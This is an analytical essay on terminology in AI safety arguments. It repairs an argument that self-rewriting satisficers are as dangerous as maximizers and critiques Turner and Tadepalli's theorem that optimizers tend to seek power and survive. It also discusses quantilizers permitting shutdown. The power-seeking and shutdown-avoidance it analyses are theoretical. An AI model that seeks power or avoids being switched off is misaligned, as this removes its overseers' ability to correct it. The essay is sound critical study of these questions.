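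The argument is invalid even if "satisficer" has only one meaning, because being as dangerous as a maximizer is no cause for alarm unless the maximizer is dangerous. A maximizer that can only choose chess moves is not. A repaired version says:

1. A threshold satisficer that can rewrite itself is as dangerous as a maximizer with the same goal and abilities.
2. A maximizer with this system's goal and abilities would be dangerous.
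3. This system is a threshold satisficer that can rewrite itself.
4. So this system is dangerous.

This version is valid, and it stays valid with any other sense of "satisficer" as long as premises 1 and 3 use the same sense. Changing the sense changes the evidence those two premises need. Premise 2 needs its own evidence in every version.

| Sense in premises 1 and 3 | Evidence needed for premise 1 | Evidence needed for premise 3 |
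|---|---|---|
| Threshold satisficer | Which acceptable options it tends to pick, and whether it would rewrite itself | It accepts any option whose expected utility is high enough |
| First-acceptable search | Which options it examines first | It stops at the first acceptable option |
| Capped maximizer | It would take drastic steps to become slightly more certain of success | Results beyond the cap add nothing to its utility |
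| Stopping maximizer | What it does before it stops, and what it leaves running | It has a stopping criterion and obeys it |
| Cost-sensitive searcher | Searching is cheap enough for it to get close to the maximum | It weighs the gain from searching against the cost |

Mixing the senses makes the argument invalid again. Suppose a delivery program checks routes in a fixed order and takes the first one that delivers the parcel on time. It satisfices in Simon's sense, but Armstrong's argument about satisficers that turn themselves into maximizers doesn't apply to it, since it can't rewrite itself. The program might still be dangerous if the first such route goes through a playground, but the danger would come from the route.

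*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) contains the most general formal result that bears on premise 1. Its satisficer picks at random, with equal probability, from the options whose expected utility reaches a threshold. In a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, there are three possible outcomes: a ghost kills the player, the player survives and eats an apple, or the player survives and eats a cherry. The utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible assignments.

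A maximizer chooses death in two of the six utility assignments and survival in four. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 always has two acceptable outcomes. It is certain to survive in the two assignments where death is worth 0 and has an even chance of surviving in the other four, so death is never the more likely result. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version, in which a larger set of outcomes is favored over a smaller one under most assignments of utility. They interpret this as a tendency to seek power, because a player who stays alive has more options.

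The theorem supports premise 1 less than it might seem to. Averaged over the six assignments, the maximizer and the satisficer both choose death a third of the time, and so does a player who ignores utility and picks an outcome at random. The general result even covers agents that *minimize* utility. The tendency to survive therefore arises because there are more ways to survive than to die, and it does not show that satisficers are as capable of doing harm as maximizers. Picking an outcome at random also assumes that the player can bring about any of them, whereas a player who pressed buttons at random might soon run into the ghost. Developers don't assign utilities at random either, so a count of assignments is weak evidence about the goals that real systems will have.

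Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to quantilizers, but only if the trusted distribution gives every option the same probability. Suppose it instead gives 98% probability to the outcome in which a system lets people switch it off, and 1% to each of two others. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ keeps the best half of the distribution. At most 2 of those 50 percentage points can come from the other two outcomes, so the quantilizer lets people switch it off with a probability of at least 48/50, or 96%, whatever its utilities. Anyone who claims that mild optimizers seek power therefore needs to specify what limits those optimizers.

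### What would the new labels cost?

The repaired argument has 45 words, up from 13. In *Danger of suggestive terminology*, Turner suggests that length needn't matter much, at least in private thought, because the brain can compress a long phrase into a single concept. One of Turner's substitutes for "optimal" is "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations". Someone who uses that phrase every day may be able to compress it, but a newcomer has to work out its meaning each time. A sensible compromise is to use the full label where a conclusion or comparison depends on it, and the short word elsewhere.

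New labels also make older work harder to find. GreaterWrong's *Satisficer* page lists five posts that Armstrong wrote between 2011 and 2015 with "satisficer" in the title, and a search for "capped maximizer" would miss them. Authors can help readers find such work by giving the old word once, next to the new one. Labels that contain the old word, such as "threshold satisficer", also help.

Another problem is premature precision. *Explication or Amelioration?* criticizes Carnap's account of clarification as biased towards exactness, and recommends starting with the needs that a concept serves. The Tool Dexterity Index, one of the measures in Lassiter and Bent's survey, shows what can go wrong otherwise. It gives a system 1 point for making the best use of a tool, −1 for misusing one and −0.5 for overlooking a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. A system that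 uses the best tool half the time and misuses tools the other half scores 0. So does a system that uses the best tool a third of the time and otherwise overlooks a better one. They get the same score even though the first might be deleting files and the second might only be slow.

Precise definitions can also be useful. Grote and Huang's example is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change published statistics. Because two numbers express the guarantee, companies and governments can negotiate over how much privacy to require, and many have adopted differential privacy. The definition came with proofs of what it guarantees, while most definitions of "agent" have no comparable proofs.

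*On Conceptual Engineering* says that mathematicians choose definitions that capture something interesting and also allow them to prove useful theorems. It also says that nobody yet has a settled account of what an agent is. The labels for the senses of "agent" are therefore the most likely to need replacing. The labels for "satisficing" are safer, because several of its senses already have formulas.
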